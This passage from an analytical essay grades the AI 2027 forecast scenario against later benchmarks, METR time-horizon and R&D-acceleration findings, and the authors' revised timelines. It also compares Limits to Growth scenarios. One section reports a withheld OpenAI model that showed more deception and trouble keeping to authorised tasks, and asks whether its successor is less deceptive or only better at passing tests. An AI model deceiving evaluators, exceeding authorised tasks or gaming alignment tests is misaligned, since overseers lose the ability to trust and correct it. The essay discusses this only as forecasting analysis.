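Progress on computer use was also a little slower than in the story, where AI agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

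Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. In a survey of predictions for AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year. Their guess for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure, while *AI 2027* came much closer.

The team combined its results by estimating how fast the world was moving compared with the story. Averaging over categories such as benchmarks and revenue gave about 65% of the story's speed. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. These figures were higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team preferred the 65% figure because it cares more about what AIs can do than about how much hardware they have.

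That choice is sensible, and it counted against the team's story, but it changes the implied dates considerably. In the story, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of that speed, the two events would come 32 and 51 months after publication, in December 2027 and July 2029. At 84%, they would come in May 2027 and July 2028.

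By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate to 70–90%. It had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and this may explain some of the increase.

None of these averages gives extra weight to the claims that matter most at the branch point. Two of the story's misses are directly relevant to the committee's vote. Harms objected early on that the leading companies would stay close together. That now looks right, and it would leave little room for a slowdown. The team thinks its biggest numerical error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI, though it suspects it chose a poor survey question. Public pressure is one of the two reasons for the vote in the slowdown ending.

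### The timelines model and its critic

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the code behind the timelines forecast as well as the text. It mainly criticised the faster-than-exponential curve for AI's time horizon. Such a curve takes the same time to reach infinity whatever AI's horizon is today. In the earlier example, it would take 60 months whether AIs can now do 15-minute tasks or only 15-second ones. titotal thought a curve with this property needed much better justification than the team had offered.

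titotal also found that a graph the team had shared did not come from its model, and gave six different stories that all fitted the existing data but led to very different futures. titotal objected to people treating this model as rigorous enough to plan their lives around, not to rough models in general.

Lifland accepted several of the mistakes and corrected the model. He still thought that growth would probably speed up in some way, and he argued that people have to plan around some guess about timing, and that ignoring the early dates is also a bet. His point about planning is fair, but it doesn't answer titotal's criticisms of the model, which were largely right.

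The faulty graph also hurt the story's reputation by making its forecast look too fast. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability. A reader in tdo's thread compared this with the four hours that the graph showed for the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against the curve. By February 2026, coding horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, which made the forecast look about 50% too fast. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the actual April 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027.

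The same kind of run puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and an 80% horizon is shorter. Going from 27 to 120 hours takes 2.15 doublings, so public models are at least about eight months behind the scenario's curve. The scenario is about the companies' unreleased models, so part of the gap would disappear if METR could test those.

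Eight months is not much larger than the measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so graders can judge claims about how fast horizons grow more safely than claims about how long they are. METR (2026) had already reported that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models.

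Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons also leave out work that is hard to grade automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is also hard to grade, and it is a large part of AI research, which the scenario's Agent-4 does better than any human.

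### Ahead on one measure, behind on another

In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026 and 90% faster by the end of the year. In February 2026, AI Futures Project considered the real speed-up well behind this, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after a METR trial found that software developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. A commenter on the project's grading argued that this made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up had grown a good deal during 2025 from a lower start.

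In November the assessment reversed. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the story.

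METR's 1.7 is ahead of the story's 1.9 for the end of the year because the story's figure covers only algorithms, while METR's covers all progress. That includes growth in computing power, which AI assistance has done little to speed up so far. If half of normal progress comes from algorithms, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as normal to raise the total to 1.7 (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7).

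At the lower end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast. If AI causes the same share of the acceleration, it speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.23. On the same assumption about algorithms, they are improving roughly 1.5 times as fast, a rate the story reached in early 2026. The evidence is therefore compatible with a world five months ahead of *AI 2027* and with one most of a year behind it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range much.

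Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the story's time horizons with agents' performance on real work inside two other companies, OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the story's time horizons were more than 110 times too long for both. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at that reliability.

Naam's comparison seriously challenges anyone who reads a time horizon as a description of an AI employee. It is less decisive as a test of *AI 2027*, because the scenario's timelines model made predictions about the kind of task METR uses. Some of the work that staff delegate may also be impossible for anyone. In addition, the scenario follows only the leading company. If Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI and Google, as some of Naam's critics suggest, both sets of data could be accurate.

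### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. The dates below refer to AGI and two narrower milestones, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would make the same choice about its whole research staff.

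| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first shift towards earlier dates mainly to faster than expected progress in AI coding. The November revision was larger, and its biggest single cause was METR's work at Anthropic. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

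This is a return to the story's year, but it isn't a clear success for their forecasting. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The story, written in April 2025, was closer on this point than the numerical model the same people ran sixteen months later. That could easily be luck, because this is a single event and the estimate has a wide margin of error.

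The new forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. Its authors want the whole industry to pause. If companies do pause in 2027, nobody will be able to score the forecast, though critics will probably count it as a miss.

### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

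Much as in the slowdown ending, OpenAI found signs of deception in its newest AI and chose caution while competitors were close behind. But OpenAI made the decision itself, without a government committee, and it was deciding whether to sell a model. The fictional committee decides whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 for its own research. OpenBrain could lose its lead by giving up the AI that does most of its research, whereas delaying a product costs some revenue. OpenAI's decision also wasn't final, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

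That quick replacement is compatible with either ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. We can't tell which of these OpenAI's decision resembles without knowing whether the later model is less deceptive or only better at passing the tests. The episode does show that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes hold back a model on safety grounds, which some readers of the race ending might have doubted. It doesn't show what the same company would do if it had much more to lose by holding back.

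### Scenarios with forecasting questions attached

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, published two scenarios with questions that people can score. In the first, developers build powerful "Tool AI" with little ability to act independently, and get many of AGI's benefits without most of its risks. The second describes "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many groups develop technologies that protect people and help them coordinate. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, using expert interviews and several rounds of comments. For Tool AI they consulted, among others, Saffron Huang, who had criticised *AI 2027* for making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable.

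The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn milestones from each scenario into public questions. This solves part of the scoring problem, because each question needs a date, a definition and a rule for deciding the answer, and each forecaster gives a probability. It also records those probabilities before the outcomes are known.

The scores, though, rate the people who answer the questions, not the scenario writers. Petrini and Erkers intended each future to be plausible under particular conditions. If Metaculus users give a milestone a 5% chance and it never happens, the users score well, but the miss doesn't count against the scenario. The $5,000 prize rewarded the quality of people's comments rather than the accuracy of their forecasts, which suits a project meant to start a discussion.

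A scenario writer could go further by publishing the probability of each milestone, both overall and under each branch. Suppose Tool AI's supporters gave a milestone an 80% chance if governments restrict autonomous agents and a 30% chance if they don't. Whatever governments did, readers could eventually score one of those two forecasts. The conditional trees described earlier could help writers choose milestones whose outcomes would change people's minds.

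### Several branches that fit at once

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains the set of branches that has been checked against events for the longest time. They used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100 under different assumptions. Growth ends in collapse in some runs, while new technology or a change in priorities prevents it in others.

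Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four runs with data on ten variables:

- business as usual, in which shortages of natural resources lead to collapse;
- the same policies with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse instead;
- rapid technological progress, in which growth stops but the decline is mild;
- a stabilised world, in which people also choose to limit population and industrial output.

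The second and third runs fitted the data best and the stabilised world fitted worst. Graham Turner's 2008 comparison had found a good match with the original business-as-usual run. Herrington used a version of the model from the early 2000s, whose developers had already seen three decades of the data, so the good fit is only partly a test of foresight.

The two best-fitting runs stay close together until about 2020, and growth stops fairly soon after that in both, but only one then leads to a steep fall in living standards. Newspapers reported that the world was "on track" for collapse, but the evidence equally supported the claim that it was on track to avoid one.

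Suppose three runs start out equally likely, and the data had a 30% chance of turning out as they did under the pollution run, 30% under the technology run and 10% under the stabilised world. The updated probabilities are 43%, 43% and 14%. The data lower the probability of the stabilised world but leave the other two runs equally likely.

Because *AI 2027* branches in October 2027, both endings share all its earlier predictions, and even a perfect record up to the vote on slowing down would not be evidence for extinction over survival. Public news would also be similar in both endings for much of 2028 and 2029. The earliest useful difference is whether OpenBrain's best AI reasons in English that its researchers can read, which it does only after a vote to slow down. Outsiders could check this within weeks of the vote if companies had to disclose it.
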